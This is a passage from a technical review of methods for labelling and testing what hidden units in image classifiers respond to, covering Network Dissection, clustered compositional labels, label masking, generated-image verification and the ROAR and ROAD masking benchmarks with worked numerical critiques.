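Suppose, for example, that a unit's map has two positions, with the value 4 in the upper one and 6 in the lower one. The classifier multiplies the upper value by 1 and the lower by 0, so the class score is 4. Grad-CAM, a common variant, sets the unit's weight to the average gradient over positions, here (1 + 0) / 2 = 0.5. The resulting map has 2 in the upper position and 3 in the lower, so it is brightest at the position that contributes nothing to the score. The map correctly shows that the unit is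 active there, but it misrepresents what produced the class score.

So the pixels that caused an activation may lie elsewhere in the image, and the later layers may ignore the activation. In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, Freiesleben (2023) says that part of a network represents a concept only if it is active when the concept is present and if removing or manipulating it changes the concept's role in the prediction. Network Dissection tests only the first condition, since the second requires silencing or altering the unit. Freiesleben also considers the evidence for the first condition weak, because units often respond only loosely to the concepts they supposedly represent. The low IoU threshold is consistent with this criticism, but a low score can also come from the method, because IoU is capped for common concepts.

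### How the cut-off changes the label

Bau and colleagues chose the 0.5% cut-off to bring out specific concepts. Zhou and colleagues varied it between 0.25% and 4% and found that more units got general labels, such as colours and textures, as it loosened. For example, one unit matched paintings at 0.5% and another matched horses, but with a looser cut-off the best label for both was "brown". A cut-off tighter than 0.5% missed some objects.

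Both labels may be correct, because a unit can respond weakly to brown things and strongly to horses, and the cut-off determines which response the label describes. But part of the shift comes from how IoU is calculated. For a colour that covers 12.5% of all pixels, loosening the cut-off from 0.5% to 4% raises the highest possible IoU from 0.04 to 0.32. The highest possible IoU doesn't rise in this way for a concept that covers very few pixels, so a loose cut-off favours widespread concepts whatever the unit responds to.

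La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, considered and rejected this objection. They also found that colours gain from wider ranges of activation and objects from narrower ones, but because colours and objects have similar average areas in their data, they concluded that size couldn't be the reason. This argument is not decisive, because the IoU adds up areas over the whole dataset, and in Broden the average colour appears in 59,250 images while the average object class appears in 491.

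Their other observation is more convincing. They compared a top range and a bottom range that contained the same share of activations, and the two produced different mixtures of labels. The amount of activation that passes the cut-off can't explain that difference.

### Five ranges for each unit

La Rosa and colleagues therefore label each unit five times, once for each range of activation. They set the ranges with k-means, a clustering algorithm that divides the unit's non-zero activations into five groups of similar values. For each group, they build a mask of the positions whose activation lies in its range and search for the best label.

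They also let the labels be logical formulas, following the Compositional Explanations method of Mu and Andreas. A formula can combine up to three concepts with AND, OR and AND NOT, as in "(cat AND white) OR dog". Testing every combination would take too long, so the search starts from the best single concepts and extends only the most promising formulas.

The main experiment used the last convolutional layer of ResNet18, a fairly small classifier trained to recognise scenes. The table gives averages over units. The third column is the share of the active area that lies inside the label, and the fourth is the share of the labelled area that is active. The last column comes from a separate sample of 128 units.

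| Range | IoU | Active area inside label | Labelled area active | Default label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 0.27 | 54% | 34% | 93% |
| 2 | 0.15 | 49% | 18% | 37% |
| 3 | 0.12 | 33% | 16% | 1% |
| 4 | 0.10 | 25% | 15% | 0% |
| 5 (highest) | 0.09 | 22% | 18% | 0% |

For comparison, Network Dissection's single labels averaged an IoU of 0.05 and the original compositional formulas averaged 0.08, both with the 0.5% cut-off. Some of that gain is automatic, because a longer formula can raise the IoU without describing the unit any better.

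A label can score highly in the lowest activation range even if the unit's activity is unrelated to the image, so the table's high scores there don't show that labels fit best where the unit is least active. If a mask covered a random 34% of the pixels and a label covered 54%, they would share 18% of the image and jointly cover 70%. That gives an IoU of 0.26, almost exactly the observed average.

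La Rosa and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by a different method. Most labels in the lowest range were unions of colours and very general concepts, such as "black OR blue OR grey", and the same few recurred across units. When they ran the method on untrained networks, every range got such labels. They call these default labels because the search returns them when activations are unrelated to content.

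In a DenseNet layer without a ReLU, where activations can be negative, the middle range contained the values near zero. In that range, 95% of the labels were default labels, compared with 5% in each of the lowest and highest ranges. Strongly negative activations therefore also appear to carry information, which a method that uses only the top 0.5% of activations would miss.

In ReLU layers, La Rosa and colleagues also report that labels become more specific as activation rises. One unit responded to streets in increasingly particular contexts. The lower activation ranges tended to mark the surroundings of what the higher ranges marked. Interpolation alone would produce some of this pattern, because the enlarged map passes through intermediate values around each peak. A ring of moderate activation around a car may get the label "road" because roads surround cars.

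Looking at more ranges also makes units seem less specialised. Mu and Andreas judged that 31% of units responded to unrelated concepts in the highest range. La Rosa and colleagues inspected 128 units over all five ranges and put the figure at about 85%. They warn that these judgements are subjective, and default labels in the low ranges may account for some of the increase. They also checked the labels by masking the images, which again raises the problem of fill values.

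### Replacing the human labels

All these methods depend on images that someone has labelled pixel by pixel. In *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, La Rosa and Gilpin (2025) replaced the human annotators with a segmentation model that outlines whichever concepts the user lists. They compared the human labels with the model's on 512 units of a ResNet18 scene classifier.

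| Range | IoU, human labels | IoU, model labels | Concepts in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 0.219 | 0.212 | 86% |
| 2 | 0.132 | 0.130 | 91% |
| 3 | 0.102 | – | 82% |
| 4 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 70% |
| 5 (highest) | 0.070 | 0.079 | 56% |

(The table leaves out the model's score for the third range. The published figures for that range repeat those for the second in every column, probably by mistake.)

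With both sources, the IoU falls by about two thirds from the lowest range to the highest. More troubling, the last column shows that almost half of the concepts in the highest range differ between the two versions, although the scores are nearly the same. The IoU is therefore little help in choosing between competing labels. Some of the differences are trivial, such as "CD player" and "video player" for the same unit. Others arise because neither list contains the right word. After La Rosa and Gilpin added concepts for shops and shop windows, one unit whose label had been about trade names got a new label with a higher IoU.

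The choice of images can produce misleading labels even when the score is high. La Rosa and Gilpin examined a classifier trained to distinguish bird species, first using general photographs with human labels. In the highest activation range, the best-aligned concepts included "pool table", with an IoU of 0.328, and "car", with 0.22. Neither concept is related to the bird dataset, but "pool table" scored eight times the threshold for a detector. The general photographs were out-of-distribution inputs for the bird classifier, even though they were unmasked. When 100 participants rated the concepts' relevance to the task from 1 to 5, these labels averaged 1.51, while labels based on bird photographs and bird-related concepts averaged 4.30.

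### Noise in the images changes the labels

Srivastava, Oikarinen and Weng (2023), in *Corrupting Neuron Explanations of Deep Visual Features*, added random noise to Broden, the image set used to label the units, and left the network unchanged. They reran Network Dissection on VGG16 and counted the units whose labels changed. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 changed about 6% of the labels in the last convolutional layer, and noise of 0.05 changed about 18%, although people could hardly see even the stronger noise. In an earlier layer, conv3_3, the figures were 0% and 0.8%.

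MILAN, a method that describes units in free text, was less stable. The same two noise levels changed 29% and 42% of its descriptions in the last layer. (The "up to 28%" in the paper's abstract refers to MILAN.)

The weights didn't change, so each unit still computed the same function of its input. Only the summary of its behaviour on a particular set of images changed. The reason may sometimes be trivial, such as when a unit's two best concepts score 0.062 and 0.060 and a slight disturbance swaps them. Srivastava and colleagues count any new Network Dissection label as a change, so a switch from "bus" to "van" would count as much as one from "bus" to "bed".

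They also altered images to give a unit a particular label. To make a bus detector look like a bed detector, their algorithm adjusted the pixels so that the unit became less active on buses and more active on beds. It altered 2,532 of Broden's 63,296 images, about 4%, and changed each pixel value by at most 3 on a scale of 0 to 255. The unit's best label became "bed", with an IoU of 0.17.

The algorithm changed 96% of the labels it targeted in VGG16's last convolutional layer, with a limit of 4 steps and fewer than 10% of the images altered. It could change 49% of them to a label chosen in advance. Colour and texture labels were harder to change than those for objects, parts, scenes and materials.

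The designed changes matter most if someone has a reason to cheat, such as a developer who supplies the images for an audit of their own model. These changes don't show that the original labels were wrong, because the unit was more active on the altered beds. The random noise is more relevant to ordinary use, since a camera or a poor transmission can produce noise of that strength. A label that stays the same across several noisy copies of the dataset is more reliable than one from a single run, but it still describes only where the unit is active.

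## Masking the image to test a label given to a unit

Network Dissection and its successors label a unit by comparing where it is active with where a concept appears. The label "cat" implies that the unit would stay active if only the cat were visible, but this comparison doesn't check that. To check it, the experimenter does a preservation test on the hidden unit by keeping the cat's pixels, hiding all the others and running the network again.

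### The label-masking score

La Rosa and colleagues, who label five activation ranges of each unit separately, included such a test among their measures of label quality and called it label masking. For one unit, one label and one range, it works as follows:

1. Run the full image x and enlarge the unit's activation map A(x) to image size.
2. Mark the positions whose activation lies in the range. They form a binary mask M(x).
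3. Hide every pixel that doesn't belong to the label, and run the network on the result, x_L.
4. Set both activation maps to zero outside M(x) and calculate their cosine similarity.
5. Average the result over the N images in which the unit is active in the range.

score = (1/N) · Σ cos( M(x) · A(x_L), M(x) · A(x) )

The cosine similarity of two lists of numbers u and v is Σuᵢvᵢ / (√Σuᵢ² · √Σvᵢ²). It equals 1 if one list is a positive multiple of the other. For lists without negative values, it equals 0 if no position is nonzero in both.

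La Rosa and colleagues do not state the fill value. Black, grey and blur would all fit their description, so nobody can reproduce the scores from the text alone or estimate how much the fill lowered them.

The test is also slow, because every candidate label requires running the images through the network again. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* (La Rosa, 2024) mentions this as an obstacle to using the score in the search for labels. The search maximises the overlap (IoU) instead, and label masking is a check afterwards.

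The table compares Network Dissection's single concepts, the compositional formulas of Mu and Andreas, and the clustered labels of La Rosa and colleagues. The first two methods use only the top 0.5% of activations, so the fairest comparison is with the clustered labels for the highest activation range, in the last column.

| Network and task | Network Dissection | Compositional | Clustered, all ranges | Clustered, highest range |
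|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, scenes | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| ResNet18, scenes (Pascal labels) | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.55 | 0.34 |
| AlexNet, scenes | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| DenseNet161, scenes | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| ResNet18, ImageNet | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| VGG16, ImageNet | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.28 |

The clustered labels usually score highest when averaged over all ranges. In the highest range, most of their advantage disappears, and for VGG16 they do worse than both older methods. Scores also vary widely between units. In the first row, the compositional labels average 0.57 with a standard deviation of 0.22.

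### Cosine similarity ignores the size of the response

Suppose a unit is active at two positions, with the values (4, 2), when the network is given the full image. The table shows the scores that different responses to the masked image would get.

| Response to the masked image | Share of the total response left | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 50% | 1.00 |
| (0.04, 0.02) | 1% | 1.00 |
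| (4, 0) | 67% | 0.89 |
| (0, 2) | 33% | 0.45 |
| (8, 6) | 233% | 0.98 |

Cosine similarity compares the pattern of activity over positions and ignores its strength, so the score is a perfect 1 if the response halves everywhere. The score drops to 0.89 if the peak is unchanged and only the weaker position falls to zero, although more of the response is left.

This property is awkward when each label belongs to a particular activation range. Activations of (10, 8) in the highest range could fall to (1, 0.8), which might lie in the lowest range, and the score would still be 1. The label would pass as a description of strong activity even though the content it names produces only weak activity.

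The score also excludes anything that happens outside the original positions, so it doesn't change if the cut-out's edges excite the unit elsewhere in the picture. This keeps some artefacts of the mask out of the result, but it also hides evidence that the mask is affecting the unit.

In an appendix, La Rosa and colleagues describe a variant that compares amounts of activation instead of patterns, so it would register a halved response. But they found its scores hard to compare across units, since units with large activations produce large differences, and the average scores were similar for all the methods. Dividing the total response to the masked image by the total response to the full one, as in the middle column above, would correct for scale and still show whether the response had shrunk.

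### How a poor label can pass

A label passes a preservation test most easily when its mask hides very little. For example, a scene label such as "bedroom" covers the whole image, so a mask that keeps only the bedroom removes nothing and the cosine similarity is automatically 1.

This may have inflated some of the scores above. La Rosa and colleagues report that most of Network Dissection's labels in the first row were scenes. The Pascal collection in the second row has labels only for colours, objects and parts of objects, and the score for the same network was 0.28 there, compared with 0.62 in the first row. The images differ too, so the missing scene labels may not explain the whole drop.

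Broad labels also have this advantage, to a lesser degree. Almost all the labels in ResNet18's lowest activation range were default labels such as "black OR blue OR grey", yet that range scored 0.64, while the highest range, which had far more specific labels, scored 0.58. A mask that keeps everything black, blue or grey leaves much of the picture visible, so the unit may keep its pattern of activity whatever it responds to.

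Narrow labels can also pass. In one experiment, La Rosa chose labels for their detection accuracy, which is the share of the labelled area where the unit is active in the given range. This favours rare concepts, because a concept that appears only once in the dataset gets perfect detection accuracy if the unit happens to be active there. The resulting labels had an average IoU of 0.01 and covered only about 1% of the units' active area, so they described the units poorly. They still scored 0.68 on label masking, though La Rosa notes that the score benefits from choosing labels this way.

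That 0.68 is hard to reconcile with the formula, which averages over every image in which the unit is active in the range. The label overlapped with the activity in only about 1% of those images, and even if they all scored 1, that 1% would add only about 0.01 to the average. Unless the published average leaves out images that don't contain the labelled concept, nearly all of the 0.68 comes from images in which the mask hid everything at the active positions.

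The score can be high even then. Suppose a unit's activations in the range are (4, 3, 4, 3), and its response to a blank image is 0.1 everywhere. The cosine similarity is 0.99 because both patterns are nearly flat. An experimenter can check for this by running a blank image with the same fill value and subtracting its response, or at least by reporting the blank image's score next to the label's.

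The shape of the mask can also make a unit pass the test when its label is wrong. The cat-shaped border of a cut-out could excite a unit that responds to pointed shapes, even if fur and eyes have no effect on it. Filling the cat-shaped area with an unrelated texture would test this. If the unit still responds, the outline may be enough to excite it.

A label can pass the test even if it is too general. A unit labeled "cat" that responds only to noses will stay active when everything but the cat is masked, because the nose is still visible. The test confirms that the cat contains something sufficient for the response, but identifying it requires smaller masks.

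### How a good label can fail

A unit may respond only when both the object and its surroundings are visible. Suppose a cat contributes 3 to a unit's input, the sofa under it contributes 3, and the unit has a bias of −4. With both visible, the response is 3 + 3 − 4 = 2. With only the cat visible, the sum is 3 − 4 = −1, which the ReLU turns into 0.

Whether the label "cat" was correct depends on what a label should describe. "Cat" may be right if the label should name what the unit detects in ordinary photographs, since the unit is active for cats on sofas, but it is incomplete if the label should name what is enough to activate the unit. The test shows this only if removing the sofa, rather than the fill that replaced it, made the unit inactive.

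The fill itself could silence the unit, especially when the object is small, because an object that covers 5% of the image leaves the other 95% to be filled. Labels for small objects may therefore score lower than equally accurate labels for large ones.

Inaccurate annotations cause a third kind of failure. If an annotator's outline leaves out a cat's ears or whiskers, the mask removes them. A unit that depends on them then fails the test, although "cat" is the right label.

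To distinguish these cases, the experimenter can uncover the hidden parts of the image a little at a time. If uncovering a narrow border around the cat restores the response, the outline was probably too tight or its edge was interfering. If the response returns only when the sofa is visible again, it probably depends on the context. As with a sliding patch, trying other fill values shows how much of the failure the fill caused.

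### When hiding content raises the response

Like a sliding patch, label masking can raise a unit's response by hiding content that inhibits it, and cosine similarity barely reflects the increase. For example, if something in the background lowers the unit's response by 4 at each of two positions, hiding it could change the responses from (4, 2) to (8, 6). The cosine similarity is 0.98, which suggests that masking left the response almost unchanged, although the total response more than doubled.

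Inhibition can also lead to a wrong label that then passes the test. If a unit has a constant of 3, it is active by default, and it might lose 5 wherever there are trees. In a landscape photograph, its response would be 3 in the sky and 0 in the woods. Network Dissection might label it "sky" because it is active there. Hiding the woods and keeping the sky leaves the response in the sky at 3, so the label scores 1. A blank grey image would also score 1, because it has no trees either.

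A deletion test reveals the mistake. If we hide the sky and leave the woods in place, the unit still responds with 3 where the sky was, because it responds to the absence of trees rather than to sky.

Compositional labels can use AND NOT to exclude a concept, but label masking doesn't test whether the excluded concept inhibits the unit. For "dog AND NOT white", the mask keeps the parts of the dog that aren't white and hides everything else. The masked image would look the same whether the white parts inhibit the unit or have no effect on it. Testing for inhibition requires adding the excluded content to an image that already activates the unit and checking whether the response falls.

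### Can people predict the effect of a patch?

A useful description of a unit should help a person predict how masking an image will change the unit's activation. Zimmermann and colleagues tested this kind of prediction in the experiment described earlier, in which people chose which of two patched photographs activates a unit more. Participants had no written label and had to work out what the unit responds to from nine reference images.

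There were five conditions, with 50 crowd workers in each:

- synthetic images optimised to excite the unit
- photographs that strongly excite it
- a mixture of five such photographs and four synthetic images
- photographs blurred everywhere except in the patch that mattered most to the unit
- no reference images

Each participant saw only one condition and answered 18 main trials about units from nine layers of the network. Before the main trials, those with reference images had to complete a practice block without mistakes. Hidden checks excluded people who answered carelessly or too quickly.

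Reference images of any kind raised accuracy only from 60% to about 67%, and the synthetic ones had no significant advantage over the others. Two of the researchers also answered the trials, and the kind of reference images they saw made little difference for them too.

The result for the blurred photographs is the most informative. People still got about a third of the answers wrong, even though these images showed them which part of each picture mattered most. The task was also easier than predicting the effect of an arbitrary patch, because the two positions were those where the patch left the activation lowest and highest.

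People did better than chance without any reference images, probably because some patches look more likely to lower the unit's activation than others. Zimmermann and colleagues list several strategies participants could have used, such as assuming that a patch near the centre or over the main object lowers activation more than one over blue sky. A description of a unit should therefore predict the result better than these guesses do, not just better than the 50% expected from chance.

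Some trials may have been harder because the patch that left the activation highest covered something that inhibits the unit. Participants could hardly have predicted this, because images that strongly excite a unit give little information about what inhibits it. The paper also describes the task as finding the patch that changes the activation less. This is the same as finding the patch that leaves it higher only if neither patch raises the activation above its original level.

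The participants never saw labels like those of Network Dissection, so the experiment doesn't directly measure how good such labels are. It would be easy to adapt for this by showing participants a label instead of the reference images and comparing their accuracy.

### Testing a label with generated images

Another way to test a label is to generate complete new pictures of the concept, which need no fill value and have no cut-out edges. Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, do this for units in the layer just before a classifier's final output. Their method has three stages:

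1. Select. For each unit, divide the 99th percentile of its activations over a set of images by the median. Keep the unit if the ratio is above 10, and collect the 20 images that activate it most.
2. Hypothesise. Crop these images to the regions where the unit is most active and group similar crops. For each group, pick two concepts from a fixed list with CLIP, a model that measures how well a text matches an image.
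3. Verify. Give each concept to a text-to-image model, generate a set of pictures, and count how many activate the unit strongly.

"Strongly" means above the activation level that only 1% of the original images exceed. The activation rate is the share of generated pictures that activate the unit above this level. For one unit in ResNet-18, the first two stages produced two candidate labels, "curly dense coat" and "small round whiskers". The activation rate was 0.98 for the coat and 0.26 for the whiskers, so the whiskers were probably just a feature shared by the animals in the top images.

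In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the labels that Ji and colleagues kept had an average activation rate of 86%, compared with 58% for CLIP-Dissect, the best earlier method, and 45% for Network Dissection.

Much of this gain comes from discarding labels. Ji and colleagues calculate the average activation rate, drop every label below it, and then average the remaining rates. If four labels have rates of 0.2, 0.4, 0.9 and 0.9, the average is 0.6. Dropping the first two raises it to 0.9, although the remaining labels are no better than before. Without the verification stage, the average in ResNet-50 was 73%, or about 1.26 times that of CLIP-Dissect. Even this comparison may overstate the method's advantage, because the first stage had already removed units without a clear preference.

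Discarding bad labels is still useful to someone who wants a short list of reliable ones. But the 86% applies only to the labels that remained, so it doesn't measure how well the method explains the network's units in general.

A high activation rate shows that pictures of the concept usually activate the unit, but not that the unit responds only to that concept. A unit that responds to any kind of fur could score 0.98 for both "curly dense coat" and "short smooth coat". Comparing the rate with those for closely related concepts would reveal this. It would also give a better baseline than the 1% built into the threshold, which applies to the original images and not to generated ones.

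Generated pictures include context that masking removes. A picture from a model prompted for a cow will probably include grass, so a unit that responds to grass could be mistaken for a cow detector. Masking the grass would reveal the error, but it introduces a fill value and an outline, which may also affect the unit's response. Because the two tests have different weaknesses, a label that passes both is more credible than one that passes only one.

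The result now also depends on the image generator. If the generator depicts a concept incorrectly or in an unusual style, a correct label can fail. Ji and colleagues examined this problem using a ResNet-18 trained on satellite images, which differ greatly in perspective and texture from the generated images. The average activation rate was 75%, compared with 84% for a ResNet-18 trained on ordinary scenes. For CLIP-Dissect's labels, the rates were 43% and 57%.

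The generator may not explain all of those drops. Ji and colleagues point out that the unfamiliar images also affect the stage that proposes the labels, so some of the labels may have been worse. Testing the unit on real satellite images of the same concepts would help separate the two causes. If the real images activate the unit and the generated ones don't, the generator is probably the cause.

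## Retraining on masked images, and filling the hole with plausible content

Training a network on masked images, or filling the hole with plausible content, can make a masked image more familiar to the network. Researchers developed both techniques mainly to compare attribution methods, which score each pixel by its importance to a prediction. Most of the experiments below therefore measure a classifier's accuracy over a test set, and none measures the activation of a hidden unit.

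### Remove and retrain

A common benchmark for attribution methods hides the pixels that a method ranks highest and measures how far the classifier's accuracy falls. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) argued that accuracy may fall because the masked images differ from the training images, not because information was lost. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with an average colour, a ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new ResNet-50 trained on images masked in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining 10% of the pixels therefore still held most of the information needed, and the original network failed largely because it had never seen such images.

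Their benchmark, ROAR (remove and retrain), works as follows:

1. Train a classifier and use the attribution method to rank the pixels of every training and test image.
2. Replace the highest-ranked share of pixels in each image with the average value of each colour channel.
3. Train a new network with the same architecture on the modified training images, starting from random weights.
4. Measure its accuracy on the modified test images.
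5. Repeat with 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels removed, training five networks each time.

The attribution method that lowers the accuracy most gets the best score. Hooker and colleagues also ran the reverse test, keeping the highest-ranked pixels and removing the rest, but the methods scored nearly the same.

### Most methods did no better than chance

Hooker and colleagues compared the methods with two rankings that don't depend on the network, one random and one from a simple edge filter. The table gives the retrained networks' accuracy on ImageNet. A lower accuracy means a better method.

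| Ranking | 10% removed | 50% removed | 90% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 72.65% | 69.13% | 63.53% |
| Edge filter | 72.89% | 71.61% | 65.94% |
| Gradient | 72.94% | 70.97% | 66.75% |
| Integrated gradients | 73.17% | 72.03% | 68.20% |
| Guided backpropagation | 72.29% | 71.18% | 70.38% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 69.35% | 41.55% | 11.09% |
| VarGrad | 69.24% | 39.23% | 10.41% |

Integrated gradients adds up gradients along a path from a black image to the real one. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad both calculate the gradient for 15 noisy copies of the image. SmoothGrad-Squared then averages the squares of these gradients, while VarGrad takes their variance.

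According to the paper's text, the three single-estimate methods did worse than a random ranking at every level. In its full results, however, guided backpropagation beat the random ranking at 10% on all three datasets, though it was clearly worse at the higher levels.

Hooker and colleagues tested ordinary SmoothGrad, which averages gradients without squaring them, on Birdsnap, a collection of bird photographs. When they removed the 90% of pixels that SmoothGrad ranked highest, the retrained network still scored 65.02%, compared with 66.65% for intact photographs and 38.12% after random removal. The remaining pixels were apparently far more useful than a random 10%.

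The sign of the scores may explain part of this. Ranking pixels by signed score puts strongly negative ones last, so they stay in the image even though they may matter as much as strongly positive ones. When Hooker and colleagues squared the scores of the single-estimate methods before ranking, these methods did slightly better than chance. A poor ROAR score can therefore reflect how an attribution map was turned into a ranking.

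### What the original network used

The retrained network differs from the one the attribution method explained. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that if accuracy falls after retraining, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. If accuracy doesn't fall, either the pixels were uninformative or other pixels held the same information.

But a network may not use all the informative parts of an image. Suppose a classifier recognises ships only by the water around them, so a correct attribution map marks the water. When the water is masked, a new network trained on the masked images learns to recognise hulls instead. Its accuracy barely drops, so ROAR gives the correct map a poor score.

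The same problem appears in the artificial data that Hooker and colleagues used to validate ROAR. Each example has 16 features, only four of which carry information about the class. They tried the worst possible ranking, with the 12 uninformative features first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, as if the ranking were good. With ROAR's retraining, accuracy stayed level until all 12 were removed, which they took as the correct result.

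However, all 16 features also contain the same random disturbance, in different strengths. A linear model can use an uninformative feature to estimate this disturbance and subtract it from the informative ones. The original model therefore almost certainly relied on the 12 uninformative features, and removing them spoiled the subtraction. A retrained model can cancel the disturbance using the four remaining features. ROAR correctly identifies which features contain class information, while the test without retraining better shows which features the original model used.

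ROAR can't test what a particular hidden unit responds to, because retraining from random weights produces new units. Unit 57 of the new network may have nothing in common with unit 57 of the old one. ROAR can still help someone choose an attribution method.

### Reading the class from the mask

Retraining also gives the new network a chance to learn from the mask. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, described this form of mask-shape leakage with mutual information, which measures in bits how much one thing reveals about another. Let C be the class, M the mask and x′ the image after filling. Then

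I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(M; C) − I(M; C | x′)

The left side is the information about the class in the filled image, which limits the accuracy of a retrained network. For example, with two equally common classes and half a bit of information, the best possible classifier has an accuracy between 75% and 89%. The first term on the right is what the image adds once the mask is known, which is what a benchmark should measure. The second is what the mask alone reveals. The third is what the mask would still add once the filled image is known. The equation holds because I(x′; C) + I(M; C | x′) and I(M; C) + I(x′; C | M) both equal the information about the class in the filled image and the mask together.

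Rong and colleagues give the example of a classifier that must tell whether an object is on the left or the right. A good attribution method marks the object, so the mask covers it and the mask's position reveals the class. If the background contains no information about the class, the first term is 0 and the second is 1 bit. With a grey fill, the hole is visible, so knowing the mask adds nothing and the third term is 0. The filled image then contains 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 bit, and a retrained network can be right every time even though the object is gone. With a seamless fill, the third term is 1 bit, so the image contains 0 + 1 − 1 = 0 bits.

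Rong and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on the masks alone, without any pixel values, to find out how much real masks reveal. They used CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes. With masks from one attribution method, accuracy reached almost 80%, compared with about 85% for a network that saw the full images. They also trained a three-layer network to detect filled pixels, and it made almost no mistakes when the fill was a fixed colour. The mask was therefore both informative and easy to recover. Because the original network's attribution map determines the mask, the mask may also reveal that network's prediction.

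Leakage lowers the scores of good attribution methods in a deletion test, because accuracy stays high after the important pixels are removed. It raises their scores in a preservation test, where higher accuracy counts in a method's favor.

### A fill that is harder to spot

Rong and colleagues tried to stop the leakage with a fill that blends into the surrounding image. Their method, noisy linear imputation, models each missing pixel as a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with a weight of 1/6 for each of the four direct neighbours and 1/12 for each of the four diagonal ones.

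Where neighbouring pixels are both missing, their values depend on each other. Suppose two adjacent pixels p and q are missing, and the weighted average of the known neighbours is 6 for p and 12 for q. The known neighbours make up 5/6 of the weight in each case, so

p = 5/6 · 6 + 1/6 · q and q = 5/6 · 12 + 1/6 · p

The solution is p ≈ 6.9 and q ≈ 11.1, which gives a gradual transition instead of a hole. A computer can quickly solve thousands of such equations together because each involves only a few pixels. Adding a little random noise then keeps a network from learning to recognise exact averages. The review *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) had already used simple inpainting in this kind of benchmark to avoid visual artefacts.

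Rong and colleagues found that they could skip retraining if they used the new fill. They ranked eight attribution methods with and without retraining, then compared the two rankings using a rank correlation that is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. In the deletion test on CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.15 with a fixed colour and 0.84 with the new fill. In the preservation test, it rose from 0.09 to 0.94. They call the version without retraining ROAD (remove and debias).

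Skipping retraining saves a lot of time. Evaluating one attribution method took 33 seconds with ROAD and 3,903 seconds with ROAR on the same hardware. ROAR's long running time had kept some researchers from using it on large datasets. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) reports ROAR results for CIFAR-10 but not for ImageNet, because testing eight methods at five levels with three repetitions required 120 training runs.

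### One set of pixels, three fills

Rong and colleagues' results show how much a benchmark depends on how the removed pixels are filled. For the table below, they used the same attribution method throughout to select which half of the pixels to remove from the CIFAR-10 images. The unmodified classifier scored 84.5% on intact images. For the generated fill, they used a generative adversarial network (GAN), which learns to fill gaps so well that a second network can't distinguish the filled pixels from real ones.

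| Fill | Accuracy of original network | Accuracy of retrained network |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed colour | 14.67% | 74.95% |
| Noisy linear | 45.63% | 67.52% |
| Generated by GAN | 66.55% | 70.72% |

With a fixed colour, these pixels can seem essential when the original network is tested and almost irrelevant when the network is retrained. The original network's score is too low because it had never seen such images. Retraining probably makes the score too high, since the new network could learn from the mask. The gap between the two scores is 60 percentage points with the fixed colour, 22 with the noisy linear fill and 4 with the generated fill.

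The fill also changes which attribution method looks best. In the deletion test without retraining, the ranking of methods with the fixed colour had a correlation of 0.43 with the ranking from the noisy linear fill and 0.14 with the ranking from the GAN. The rankings from the noisy linear fill and the GAN had a correlation of 0.78. Retraining raised all three correlations, to between 0.68 and 0.82.

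Rong and colleagues also asked whether deletion and preservation tests favour the same methods. They presented better agreement between the tests as an advantage of their fill, but the results in their appendix are more mixed. The table shows the rank correlation between the two tests on CIFAR-10 and on Food-101, a collection of larger photographs of dishes.

| Fill | CIFAR-10, retrained | CIFAR-10, not retrained | Food-101, retrained | Food-101, not retrained |
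|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed colour | −0.01 | 0.01 | −0.26 | 0.32 |
| Noisy linear | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.26 | −0.03 |
| Generated by GAN | 0.32 | −0.07 | 0.32 | −0.44 |

ROAD uses the noisy linear fill without retraining. On CIFAR-10 it makes the two tests agree much more closely, but on Food-101 their rankings are unrelated. Rong and colleagues point out that the methods scored so similarly on Food-101 that small differences could change their order. ROAD keeps its other advantage on Food-101, where its rankings with and without retraining still correlate at 0.81 in both tests.

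The GAN's fill hides the mask best of the three, but on CIFAR-10 it brings the deletion and preservation tests into less agreement than the noisy linear fill does. This result is harder to explain, because the GAN should bring the most agreement if leakage is the main reason the tests disagree. Some disagreement may be legitimate, as Rong and colleagues suggest, because a method can be good at finding irrelevant pixels and poor at finding the most relevant ones. The two tests would then disagree even with a perfect fill.

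Despite these findings, fixed colours remain in use. *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion* (Sakib, Aranya and colleagues, 2026) tests explanations of networks that assign a class to every pixel. The researchers fill masked pixels with an average value, do not retrain the network, and measure its mean probability for a class inside the object's outline. The method that scored best in their deletion test also ranks regions by masking them, so the ranking and the score come from nearly the same operation. A different method scored best when they started from a blank image and put the highest-ranked pixels back.

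### Scattered pixels and solid blocks

The mask's geometry still affects the result after retraining or with a better fill. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, removed pixels at random from bird photographs, either individually or as a single rectangle, and retrained the network each time. Both ways of choosing pixels are independent of the network and of what the picture shows.

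| Share removed | Scattered pixels | One rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.56% | 65.86% |
| 50% | 70.99% | 28.15% |
| 90% | 61.95% | 5.33% |

A retrained network can make up for scattered gaps, because neighbouring pixels are similar. A rectangle can hide a bird's entire head.

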